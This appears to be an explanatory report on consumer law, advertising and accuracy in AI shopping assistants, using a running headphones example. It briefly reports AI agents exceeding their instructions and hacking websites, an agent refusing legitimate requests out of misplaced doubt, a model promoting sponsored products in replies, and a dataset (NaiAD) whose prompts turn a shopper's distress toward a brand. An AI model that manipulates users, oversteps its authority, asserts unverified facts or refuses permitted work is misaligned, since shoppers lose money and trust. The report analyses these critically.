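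Some of those questions come up in the CMA's hypothetical case of an agent that buys things, switches suppliers and cancels subscriptions. The CMA suggests safeguards, as illustrations rather than rules, including disclosing incentives and affiliations, requiring confirmation for high-risk actions, keeping audit logs and making clear who is liable if the agent exceeds its instructions. It is still unsettled who bears the loss when an agent with a standing instruction buys the wrong headphones.

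The largest companies must also consider competition law. The UK legal risks listed in Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* include consumer steering and agents that favour a dominant platform's own services.

### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out the test for deception that it still uses:

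1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was deceived or that the company meant to deceive. It judges the overall impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so an answer made up of true sentences can still be deceptive. Omitting a useful fact is deceptive only if that fact was needed to stop a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people.

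If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. A chatbot can adapt its sales pitch to one person, so a natural extension would be to judge a message written for a lonely shopper by its likely effect on lonely shoppers.

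The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually treats facts about cost, safety, performance and durability the same way. It would probably judge the headphones examples as follows.

| What the assistant writes | How the test probably applies |
|---|---|
| "Only two left" when the shop has 200 | Deceptive, because it is an express false claim |
| A warning about ear pads for pair A only | Deceptive, because it implies that pair B's ear pads last longer |
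| "Pair B's velvety sound" | Lawful, because the FTC rarely pursues subjective claims or obvious exaggeration |
| "My pick would be pair B", when the commission decided the pick | Deceptive, because an opinion must not misrepresent its basis |
| "Are you sure you want to settle for worse sound?" | Deceptive only if pair A does not sound worse |

Disclaimers often fail to correct a misleading message. The FTC warned in 1983 that fine print may not be enough, and that a seller may break the law if the first contact is deceptive, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. If an American operator's assistant spends ten messages favouring pair B, the operator therefore shouldn't rely on disclosing its commission at checkout.

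The FTC is more cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because sellers of such products want customers to come back. This reasoning fits shopping assistants poorly, because even a shopper who can tell whether a detergent works can't tell whether the assistant left out a better one.

### Payment behind a ranking

LendEDU, a website that compares student loans and other financial products, told visitors that its information was "objective" and "unbiased". In 2020 the FTC alleged that it had sold higher rankings and ratings to the companies it listed. Emails with advertisers showed that a company's rank depended on how much it paid per click, according to Mondaq. The FTC also alleged that employees and their families, friends and associates had produced 90% of LendEDU's 126 reviews on Trustpilot.

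LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 in a settlement, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument. The FTC's final order forbids the company to misrepresent how objective its rankings are, how payment influences any of its content, or what connections it has with other companies. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can seek penalties for each violation of an order like this one. These powers are a much weaker deterrent than the CMA's power to fine a company up to 10% of its turnover.

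The argument applies easily to an operator that promises "unbiased recommendations" while its assistant favours pair B because of a $24 commission. An operator that makes no such promise is harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to show that the answer itself implies independence. The FTC could begin with the answer's format, since it has already applied the deception test to advertisements that look like something else (FTC, 2016), and a paid recommendation written in the same voice as the rest of a chat may be a good example. It could also cite experimental evidence, since few people in the e-book experiment suspected that the assistant was biased.

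The FTC's Endorsement Guides also call for disclosure of connections that might affect how much weight people give an endorsement. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that the guides should in theory apply to AI agents, but say it is not yet clear whether regulators will enforce them.

### Dark patterns and unfairness

Section 5's ban on unfair practices can cover designs that push people into a purchase without deceiving them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has used Section 5 and a separate law on online subscriptions against dark patterns. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over button layouts that led players to buy things by accident.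 In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. An assistant that treats "sounds good" as an order for pair B would cause accidental purchases much as Epic's buttons did.

The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. A million shoppers who each lose $20 would therefore be easier to protect under US law than under the EU's AI Act. The FTC would have more difficulty showing that the shoppers could not reasonably have avoided the loss, since anyone can open another tab and compare prices. It could argue that people have no reason to check for a bias they don't suspect.

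### Recent action by the FTC and the states

No FTC or CMA case has yet tested an AI shopping assistant that favours paying sellers. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's AI cases, such as its 2024 case against DoNotPay and its "AI lawyer", concerned exaggerated marketing, not conflicts of interest. The agency has since become more reluctant to act against AI companies. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant it had accused of generating reviews with invented details. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) mentions agents that exceeded their instructions and hacked websites,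 not shopping advice.

The most relevant document is a policy statement that the FTC (2026) proposed on 1 July and does not appear to have finalised. The FTC argues that AI companies have led consumers to expect the best answer their systems can give, so steering answers towards undisclosed aims may be deceptive. It quotes the companies' own marketing as evidence, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026).

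The FTC's main concern is ideology, but the reasoning applies at least as well to commissions. National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) describes ideological aims as only one kind of undisclosed objective. In its summary, the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says a disclosure must make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of those consumers requested or would expect. "We may earn a commission" would hardly meet that standard. Few operators would want to publish a statement that does, such as "We recommend partners' products even when others suit you better."

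Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the FTC must find that a company made a representation rather than assume it did. For some implied claims, that finding requires evidence of what reasonable consumers understand. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) oppose the proposal on free-speech grounds. They argue that every model reflects its developer's choices, that no neutral version exists, and that the government is not allowed to decide which outputs are accurate enough.

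The free-speech objection is strong for political answers but much weaker for hidden commissions. American courts give advertising less protection than other speech, and they give misleading advertising none. The ranking the assistant would have produced without the payment also provides a neutral comparison. The three groups themselves accept that the FTC can act against specific false statements that cause commercial injury.

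State AI laws mostly deal with whether people know they are talking to a machine. California's 2019 law applies when someone uses a bot to knowingly deceive a person in order to encourage a sale or influence an election, while Utah's covers any supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* reports that Maine has such a law too. Neither these laws nor the EU's similar rule covers hidden commissions. The states' general laws against deceptive selling are more useful against those, and many let consumers sue, which Section 5 of the FTC Act does not.

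### A bill on paid answers

US Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* on 25 August 2026. The bill would apply to chatbots and AI search summaries whose operators have more than 50,000 monthly users (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, 2026). Operators would have to disclose when a commercial arrangement leads the assistant to mention or recommend a product, or influences a ranking or an omission in general advice. They would also have to make a disclosure when the assistant includes an affiliate link or uses a system prompt that a third party has supplied or funded under such an arrangement.

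The notice would have to appear with or before the content, be visible without scrolling and name the type of relationship. Users could ask at any time whether a commercial arrangement had influenced an answer, and the operator would have to keep an internal register of its deals. Injured consumers could sue for their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If the operator broke the rules wilfully or knowingly, a court could award up to three times that amount.

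The bill covers omissions, so it would apply if the assistant left out the warning about pair B's ear pads because of a deal with the seller. It is less clear whether a retailer would have to disclose that it promotes pair B for a higher margin, because the bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange that influences the answer. The main remedy is still a notice, and labels had little measurable effect in the e-book experiment. However, the bill would forbid operators from presenting sponsored content as the product of "organic AI reasoning". If courts read that broadly, an operator could not have the model argue for a sponsored product as if the product had been chosen on merit, even with a label.

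### The case for a duty of loyalty

Some lawyers and legislators think an assistant should owe its user loyalty, as a lawyer or a buyer's estate agent does. Under ordinary agency law, an agent must act for the benefit of the principal, the person it represents, and may not take money from the other side without the principal's informed consent. For example, a person hired to choose headphones for a shopper could not secretly accept $24 from the seller of pair B. Software can't owe legal duties, so their proposals place them on the companies behind it.

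Genasci Smith and colleagues propose requiring developers and operators of consumer agents to act in users' best interests within the assigned task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. They consider this duty most important in areas such as finance and health. They argue that disclosure alone is not enough because people need time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and often cannot see the options the agent rejected. Their example is Alexa for Shopping, which does not tell users how it weighs Amazon's profit margins and advertising relationships against their interests.

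Agents that buy without asking are another argument for a duty of loyalty. Bartholomew and Becher point out in The Regulatory Review that consumer law assumes a person deliberates at some point in the transaction. If an agent orders pair B overnight, there may be no sales talk for a regulator to examine, but a duty of loyalty would still apply to the agent's choice.

Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and later formally introduced the bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It would require large platforms to let in agents that users bring from elsewhere, so a shopper could send an independent agent to Amazon. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* puts the threshold for large platforms at 50 million US customers or subscribers. In return, the agents would owe their users a "duty of loyalty", according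 to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* explains that the draft would require the companies behind these agents to register with the FTC and keep records that users can review. The companies could not use people's data for advertising or remove their duties by contract. Like Magaziner's bill, Warner's will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to start again.

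### Objections and replies

A duty of loyalty forbids the operator of a shopping assistant to put its own income ahead of the user's interests, but it does not require a perfect result. A separate duty of care governs how thorough the search must be. An assistant that misses a $95 offer because a feed was out of date has been inaccurate, but this does not breach the duty of loyalty. Operators may still be unsure how many shops an assistant has to check before a recommendation is in the user's "best interests", and this uncertainty adds to the cost of compliance.

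An agent can also be too cautious. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, which turns legal duties into tests with 47 scenarios, describes a model that refused legitimate requests because it wrongly doubted its authority. An agent that asks for permission at every step may be loyal, but it saves the shopper little time.

The objection about free services is more serious. Without commission, an operator may have to charge its users, and people with little money would be the first to lose access. The UK banned commission on retail investment advice at the end of 2012, and a 2016 review by the government and the financial regulator found that many people with modest savings could not get affordable advice. But a chatbot's answer costs very little compared with an hour with a human adviser, so a ban on commission should exclude far fewer shoppers. A duty of loyalty could also allow sellers to help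 pay for the service through clearly separate advertising, as long as it had no influence on the advice.

It is also unclear whom an assistant works for. Shoppers don't expect a salesperson in an electronics shop to recommend a competitor, and a sponsored agent inside ChatGPT openly represents the seller. Under Warner's bill, an assistant would owe loyalty to a user who had expressly authorised it. A platform's own agent would owe its users a duty of care, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon*. A good general rule would base the duty on whom a reasonable user believes the assistant represents. An operator could then avoid the duty by saying plainly that its assistant is there to sell, but not if it advertises the assistant as "your personal shopper".

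Extending the duty to developers, as Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, is harder to justify, because a company that licenses its model to thousands of shops cannot know which of them earns $24 on pair B. It would make more sense to hold the developer responsible for payments it receives itself and for biases it trains into the model.

Another difficulty is that directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders, who profit when users buy the more expensive product. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this objection to similar duties for social media companies in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Jack Balkin, the law professor whose proposal they criticised, replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. That resolves the formal conflict, but an operator that relies on commission would still have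 a strong incentive to interpret its duty narrowly.

Finally, critics can say that existing law is enough. If an operator lies about its independence or hides a payment that matters, the FTC can already act, and the CMA can impose a large fine. A strict duty of loyalty would add most where the operator has been honest. Suppose an assistant clearly states that it favours partners, then buys pair B for a shopper when the headphones in pair A are just as good and $20 cheaper. There may be no deception, but under the duty the operator would be liable unless the shopper had knowingly agreed to that trade-off.

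## Keeping paid promotion out of the advice

An operator can avoid many of these legal problems by deciding, before it writes a prompt or trains a model, how money from sellers may affect an answer. A model with no information about which sellers pay cannot favour them because they pay. If the model has that information, the operator has to monitor how it affects the answers in every conversation.

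### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the model writing the answer knows about sponsors | What the shopper sees | What outsiders can check | Income the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | Nothing | Recommendations only | That no ads appear, but not whether sellers pay in other ways | Advertising income |
| Ads in a separate labelled block | Nothing, because another system picks the ad | An answer, then a marked ad | The label and its position; the answer's independence only by comparing many answers | Extra sales from promoting products in the advice |
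| Sponsored products first, described neutrally | Nothing, if ordinary software sets the order | A paid product at the top of the list, ideally with a label | The order, and the descriptions against the catalogue | Extra sales from persuasion |
| Promotion written into the reply | Which product to promote | One text that mixes advice and selling | Very little from a single reply | Nothing at first, though users may leave |

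An operator that carries no advertising can still take commission, so "no ads" is a weaker promise than "no money from sellers". An ad-free assistant that earns an undisclosed $24 commission on pair B has the same conflict of interest as before, and no label warns the shopper.

ChatGPT is the largest example of the separate block. One system writes the answer. Another turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to look for matching ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model trained for this task then interprets the chat and proposes candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the system also runs auctions among advertisers. ChatGPT sends the answer without waiting for the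 ad, so a fault in the ad service does not delay it.

In this design, information flows from the conversation to the ad system and should not flow back. This is hard to maintain when the shopper sends the next message, because the model needs the ad's content to answer a question like "Is the pair in the ad any good?" The operator can pass the ad to the model then, marked as an advertisement, and otherwise keep it out of the conversation history.

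An operator that wants to sell the top position but keep the descriptions neutral should have the model describe every product before the software sorts them. If the model receives a sorted list, it may treat the top position as a sign of quality and describe that product more favorably.

Promotion in the reply earns the most, and the e-book experiment gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose 1,000 people buy headphones, and pair B sells at the rates from that experiment, which are 26.8% when the assistant only places it first and 61.2% when it argues for it. Headphones would probably sell at other rates. At a commission of $24 per sale, the operator earns $6,432 with placement and $14,688 with persuasion, a difference of $8,256. If the 344 extra buyers would otherwise have chosen pair A, the operator's whole gain comes from the $6,880 more that they pay and the $1,376 less that the sellers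 keep.

### What the weight on commission means

The ranking formula from the first section puts a number on the conflict of interest:

score = value to the shopper − price + *w* × commission

Suppose each pair is worth $150 to the shopper. Pair A ($100, no commission) and pair B ($120, $24 commission) then score as follows.

| Weight *w* | Score of pair A | Score of pair B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
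| 0 | 50 | 30 | Pair A |
| 0.5 | 50 | 42 | Pair A |
| 0.83 (20/24) | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 1 | 50 | 54 | Pair B |

The weight also limits how much a shopper can lose. A product can outrank the shopper's best choice only if *w* times its extra commission is at least as large as the shopper's loss. If the operator has estimated the values correctly, a *w* of 0.1 and a maximum commission of $24 limit the loss to $2.40 per purchase, though small losses still add up across many shoppers.

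Under a rule of *w* = 0, commission has no effect on the ranking. The operator could move the $24 from pair B to pair A, or double it, and the assistant would recommend each pair as often as before. The simplest way to follow the rule is to leave commission out of the data that the ranking software and the model receive, and have a separate accounting system collect it after the sale.

The operator can still earn money under this rule. If a shopper who travels by train would pay $25 more for pair B's noise blocking, pair B scores 55 and pair A 50. The assistant recommends pair B because it suits the shopper better, and the operator earns its $24.

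Using commission only to break ties can still steer shoppers to a worse product, even though the tied products have the same score. If the operator rounds scores to whole stars, many products that are not really equal will tie, and the one with the highest commission will win every time. Breaking ties by price or at random avoids this.

### How bias returns when the weight is zero

Nobody can observe the $150 directly, so the assistant estimates it from reviews, specifications and what the shopper has said. If it overestimates pair B's value by more than $20, pair B wins even with *w* at zero. Anything that inflates the estimate or removes pair A before scoring therefore works like a hidden weight.

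Paid promotion is easiest to overlook in the catalogue. Suppose the operator lists only shops that pay at least 10% commission, and pair A's shop pays nothing. The assistant can rank everything in its catalogue honestly and still send the shopper to pair B. "Commission does not affect our rankings" would be true, but the shopper would still pay $20 too much. For that promise to protect shoppers, the operator also has to list sellers that pay no commission.

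Retrieval can have the same effect in a full catalogue. An assistant may score only the 50 headphones that its search returns out of 5,000. If the search ranks products by past clicks, and sellers bought many of those clicks, advertising influences which products the assistant compares. An engineer can check for this by scoring a random sample of the products that the search left out. If some of them would have made the final list, and most of those come from sellers that pay nothing for promotion, the search is biased.

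A model trained on past sales favors products that were promoted in the past, even after the operator removes the commission from the formula. If pair B held the paid top position for a year and outsold pair A by three to one, a model trained to predict purchases will learn that shoppers prefer pair B, although many of them bought it because it came first. To avoid this, the operator can show products in random order to a small share of shoppers and train only on their choices, or train on outcomes such as returns.

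An operator can also reintroduce the weight by hand when choosing a system prompt. Suppose a team never tells its model about commission, but tries twenty versions of the prompt and keeps the one that earns the most. That version may happen to praise expensive products, in which case the team has introduced bias without intending to. Teams should therefore choose between versions without looking at revenue, or reject any version that raises revenue and makes the recommendations worse. Even then, text from outside tools can bring in advertising that the operator never sold.

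### What the companies promise

OpenAI announced its plans for advertising in January 2026, in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), with five principles:

- **Mission alignment:** advertising supports OpenAI's mission and wider access to AI.
- **Answer independence:** ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are separate and clearly labelled.
- **Conversation privacy:** advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
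- **Choice and control:** users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

OpenAI planned to place the first ads below the answer. It also ruled out ads for users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. When testing began, OpenAI added that people on the free plan can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

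ChatGPT's ad business then grew quickly. In August, OpenAI announced that it would extend ads to 31 European countries, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The first test covered only logged-in users, but Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* later reported that US advertisers could also reach logged-out users.

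OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise of independent answers, but it has changed how it chooses ads and where they appear. In February, it said that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant ad first. By October it was running auctions, which can take relevance into account, but bids presumably now help decide which ad appears. New ad formats have also moved beyond the space under the answer. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads, which OpenAI planned to test first while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image.

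Sponsored Agents are the largest exception in practice. The promise covers only ChatGPT's own answers, so an agent that a shopper reaches through an ad for pair B can promote pair B in every sentence.

Other large companies separate ads from advice differently. Google has placed ads marked "Sponsored" inside some AI Overviews since 2024, so an ad can appear in the middle of generated advice. Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that Rufus, its shopping assistant at the time, might write text to accompany their ads based on the conversation. This is closer to having the assistant write promotion, even if the text stays in a sponsored slot.

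Like Consumer Reports, Anthropic has declined advertising, saying in February 2026 that its chatbot Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. That promise covers Anthropic's own chatbot, but not the assistants other companies build on the same models. Those models can promote products when told to, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the e-book experiment.

### Which promises outsiders can check

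Anyone with a ChatGPT account can check whether ads are labeled and where they appear, and any Plus subscriber can check that the plan shows no ads. Researchers can use test accounts to look for ads beside questions about health or politics, though they will see only a tiny sample of conversations.

Answer independence is much harder to check. A researcher could put the same questions to a free account and a Plus account and count how often each recommends advertisers' products. This would take many repetitions because ChatGPT's picks vary so much by chance. The two plans may also use different models. And if training had made ChatGPT favour advertisers, it would favour them on both plans, so the comparison would show no difference. Comparing answers before and after a seller starts advertising would detect some of this bias, as long as the researcher allowed for other changes, such as new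 reviews.

Outsiders can't confirm that advertisers never receive conversations, because that depends on OpenAI's internal data flows. Even without receiving any text, a seller whose ad appears only in chats about noisy trains knows what a person who clicks on it was discussing. Only internal records of product decisions could show whether OpenAI keeps its promise to put trust ahead of revenue. The yearly independent audit under the DSA may cover some of these records.

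OpenAI's own evidence is thin. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. That may be because people do not mind the ads or because they do not notice them. Trust would probably also stay stable if users had no way to tell whether ads affected the answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes planned pilots with two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, to check whether ads appear in suitable conversations. These checks are mainly for advertisers worried about their reputation, and they do not test the answers.

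### Where people prefer to see ads

Two datasets published in 2026 deal with ads inside model answers. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 258 real chatbot conversations with a short ad. They placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Raters compared two versions at a time on six questions, including which read more naturally and in which the ad was easier to notice. They did this once with the ad marked "Sponsored" and once without a label, which gave 18,576 judgments.

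The researchers turned these judgments into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so each position would get 0.25 if people liked them all equally.

| Position of the ad | Natural, no label | Easy to notice, no label | Natural, labelled | Easy to notice, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Early in the answer | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
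| Late in the answer | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| After the answer | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The ad position that read most naturally was also the hardest to notice, with or without a label. The contrast was sharpest without labels: an ad before the answer was easier to notice than one late in the answer in an estimated 98% of comparisons, but the late ad read more naturally in about 75%. These estimates exclude ties and are calculated by dividing one position's score by the sum of both positions' scores. With labels, the difference in visibility between the two least noticeable positions is small enough that it could be due to chance. There was also an exception to the pattern, since unlabelled ads after the answer were both more natural and easier to notice than those early in it.

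When the ads had no labels, raters most often judged the version with the ad in the late position, where it was hardest to see, "more trustworthy and less manipulative". An operator that chose its design by asking users which felt least manipulative could therefore end up with the best-hidden advertising. Ai and colleagues cite an earlier study of 179 people by Tang and colleagues, in which users often failed to recognise ads in chatbot replies and sometimes preferred the replies that did not disclose them.

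Labeling the ads changed where raters preferred to see them. Without labels, the late position scored highest for overall preference, at 0.35. With labels, raters preferred the ad after the answer, at 0.36, and said they would be most likely to click it there. So of these four positions, placing labeled ads after the answer best suits both users and advertisers.

The raters knew that each version contained an ad and had to find it, while ordinary shoppers would be reading for the advice. The raters were university students and researchers, and the paper gives their number as 12 in one place and about 30 in another. The scores compare positions only with each other, so they do not show what share of people would overlook an ad. Every ad was part of the text, so the benchmark did not test ads in a box with its own border and background.

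Language models appear unreliable for choosing the layout. When given three options, none of eight leading models predicted the raters' answers correctly more than about half the time. Even the most consistent model changed its verdict in about a quarter of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

### Training models to blend ads in

*NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset meant to improve ads in replies. It contains 58,999 replies with an advertisement worked into the text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote nearly all of them, and 623 come from sponsored passages in YouTube videos. Each reply has four scores from 1 to 5: relevance and coherence, which represent the user's interest, and the ad's effectiveness and how likely the reader is to want to click, which represent the advertiser's. A language model gave most of the scores, and the researchers corrected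 them using 684 replies that people had scored.

The replies connect a question to a product in four ways: through shared values, shared style, emotion, or a similar way of working. Emotion comes closest to manipulation as defined here. The instructions tell the model to find the fear or desire behind a request and "channel that exact energy toward the brand's offering". If a shopper says train noise leaves them close to tears, a model following these instructions would present pair B as relief. The noise is a good reason to buy headphones that block it, but the shopper's distress doesn't justify paying $20 more for an equally good pair.

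After training on about 10,000 of the better replies, a model improved on all four scores in 100 test cases. Relevance rose from 59% to 85% of the maximum, and the wish to click from 54% to 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interests of users and advertisers need not conflict, but none of the four scores measures whether the user ends up with the right product. A fluent, relevant reply that persuades a shopper to buy pair B would score well on all four, even though the shopper would lose $20.

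*NaiAD* also does not measure whether readers recognise the advertising. Its effectiveness score measures whether they clearly perceive the brand, which they can do without knowing that somebody paid for the mention. An ad must fit in seamlessly to get full marks. Given the results of *LLMAdBench*, a model trained to do this may well produce ads that people are less likely to recognise.

Zhang and colleagues also found that examples from the dataset help a model reach chosen levels of user benefit and commercial benefit separately. They suggest that an operator could promote products more strongly to people who are browsing and give cautious users seamless, low-key brand mentions. Each user would then have their own *w* in the ranking formula, and the most cautious would get the ads that are hardest to spot. The researchers point out that the same controls could let an operator cap commercial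 influence. They warn that their methods could produce manipulative advertising and want every system built on them to label sponsored content.

### The case for advertising

The best argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't pay. OpenAI's cheapest plan costs $8 a month in the US, which is more than some users can afford. OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads help it keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week.

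This argument supports ads in a separate block. OpenAI says such ads in ChatGPT were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. The argument is much weaker for promotion inside the advice, because free users would then fund the service through worse purchases, without knowing how much they were losing.

The same figures show why an operator might be tempted to let commissions influence its advice. A billion dollars a year in ad revenue, spread over more than a billion weekly users, is less than $1 per user. The users who saw ads must have brought in more than that, since many others paid for an ad-free plan or lived in countries the ads had not yet reached. Even so, one $24 commission on pair B is worth at least as much as a year of ad revenue from 24 average users.

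Advertising can also help people find sellers they didn't know about. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* reports that 93% of the visitors ChatGPT ads brought to the bag maker Portland Leather were new to it. For another brand, 67% of the additional purchases came from new customers. These figures are consistent with ads introducing people to unfamiliar sellers, but they come from firms that measure advertising for sellers, and they do not show whether the buyers were happy with what they found.

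An assistant that relies on reviews can miss good new products. Suppose a small company launches a $90 pair of headphones that is as good as pair A. The assistant is unlikely to mention the new pair because it has no reviews yet, so a labelled ad under the answer may be the only way the shopper hears about it. The shopper can then ask the assistant to compare the two pairs, and if the operator has kept *w* at zero, the reply will not depend on who paid for the ad.

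## Presenting products, prices and comparisons accurately

An assistant that ignores commission can still recommend the wrong headphones if its prices are out of date. If it quotes an old price of $130 for pair A, which now sells for $100, then pair B at $120 looks $10 cheaper when it is $20 more expensive. A shopper who buys pair B loses $20, the same as with a biased ranking, and EU law can treat the answer as misleading even if nobody intended to mislead.

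### What "wrong 86% of the time" counts

Two companies published tests of such errors in the autumn of 2026. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about laptops, mattresses, sunscreen and other goods. It asked each version every question five times and collected 8,794 answers, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). It found a "repeatable factual conflict", meaning that answers contradicted each other on an easily checked detail, on 86% of the questions.

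Cawley (2026) wrote in *Study* that the chatbots were "wrong 86% of the time", but that figure is a percentage of questions, each of which had about 40 answers. A question would apparently count as a conflict even if most of its answers were right, for example if seven of the eight versions gave the right price for a laptop and one kept giving a wrong price.

As a rough calculation, suppose that each of the eight versions gets a question wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one wrong version is enough for a conflict. The share of questions with a conflict is then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, which reaches 86% when *p* is only about 22%. Chatbots that read the same web pages will often make the same mistake, so the true error rate could be well above 22%, but it is still a different quantity from the headline figure.

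Questions that asked for a comparison of two products produced conflicts 97% of the time, compared with 75% for simple factual questions. Comparisons contain more facts that can conflict, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that models are worse at comparing.

The price results are more useful to someone building an assistant. Of 913 prices that Product.ai could check, 85% matched the current listing. The wrong ones were off by a median of $300, and the researchers found "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". Ordinary price changes are rarely that large, even for laptops and televisions, so I suspect many of these errors came from quoting the price of a different size or configuration.

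The News International also gives rates of "costly errors", from 14% for paid Perplexity to 56% for free Gemini, but does not define the term. Claude's rate was 44% for the free version and 21% for the paid one, while Gemini's was nearly the same for both.

Product.ai has a commercial interest in alarming results. The British consumer organisation Which? has no such product to sell, and it also found inaccurate and risky advice when it put 40 questions to six AI tools and had experts assess the answers. But the questions covered subjects such as personal finance, health and travel, so the results provide little evidence about prices.

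### Where wrong prices and specifications come from

The second company, BeSeenByAI, sells services that make websites more visible to AI systems. It checked 1,101 pricing pages and found that about a third showed no prices to an automated reader, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). The researchers then took 136 websites with no visible price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, what each brand charged. About 78.5% of the answers stated a price.

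The assistants gave different numbers for 38 sites, or 39% of those where the researchers could compare answers. A check by hand explained the differences:

- In ten cases, an assistant had the right company but the wrong price.
- In six, an assistant had confused the company with a namesake.
- In 17, the assistants had quoted prices for different subscription plans, or a monthly price against a yearly one.
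- In four, the prices hardly differed, and the last case came from a mistake in the researchers' data.

Of the 38, 16 were plain mistakes, or about one in six of the sites compared. The 17 mismatched plans also matter, because showing a monthly price beside a yearly one misleads buyers even if both are correct. Many of these sites seem to sell software subscriptions, so the rates may not apply to headphones. When a page showed its price clearly, the assistants disagreed roughly one-sixth as often.

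Shopping agents make similar errors with specifications. *Shopping Companion* (2026), a benchmark for these agents, analyzes 69 failed attempts by GPT-5. In 27 of them, the agent asserted a feature that it had not confirmed on the product page, typically because the product's title suggested it. For example, an agent could infer noise cancelling from a name like "Silent Commuter". A language model sorted the failures into categories, so the exact number in each category is uncertain.

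### How errors affect trust

A study led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest, published in August 2026, tested how people react to wrong advice. The researchers interviewed 25 people who had encountered incorrect AI output while shopping, then ran an experiment in which 590 people from 15 European countries each read a scenario where an assistant gave either an accurate or an invented recommendation. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the study in detail.

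People's average score for how badly the assistant had violated their expectations was 4.48 after the invented recommendation and 2.18 after the accurate one. Those who felt more let down tended to trust the assistant less, and those who lost more trust were less willing to buy the product or use the assistant again. Once the researchers accounted for the loss of trust, the invented recommendation had no significant further effect on these intentions. However, they randomised only what people read, so the links from disappointment to trust and from trust to willingness to buy are correlations. The study also did not involve any real purchases.

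Some participants also saw a notice about how the system worked, but it did not significantly soften their reaction to a wrong answer. In the interviews, people cared more about changes that would prevent future errors than about apologies.

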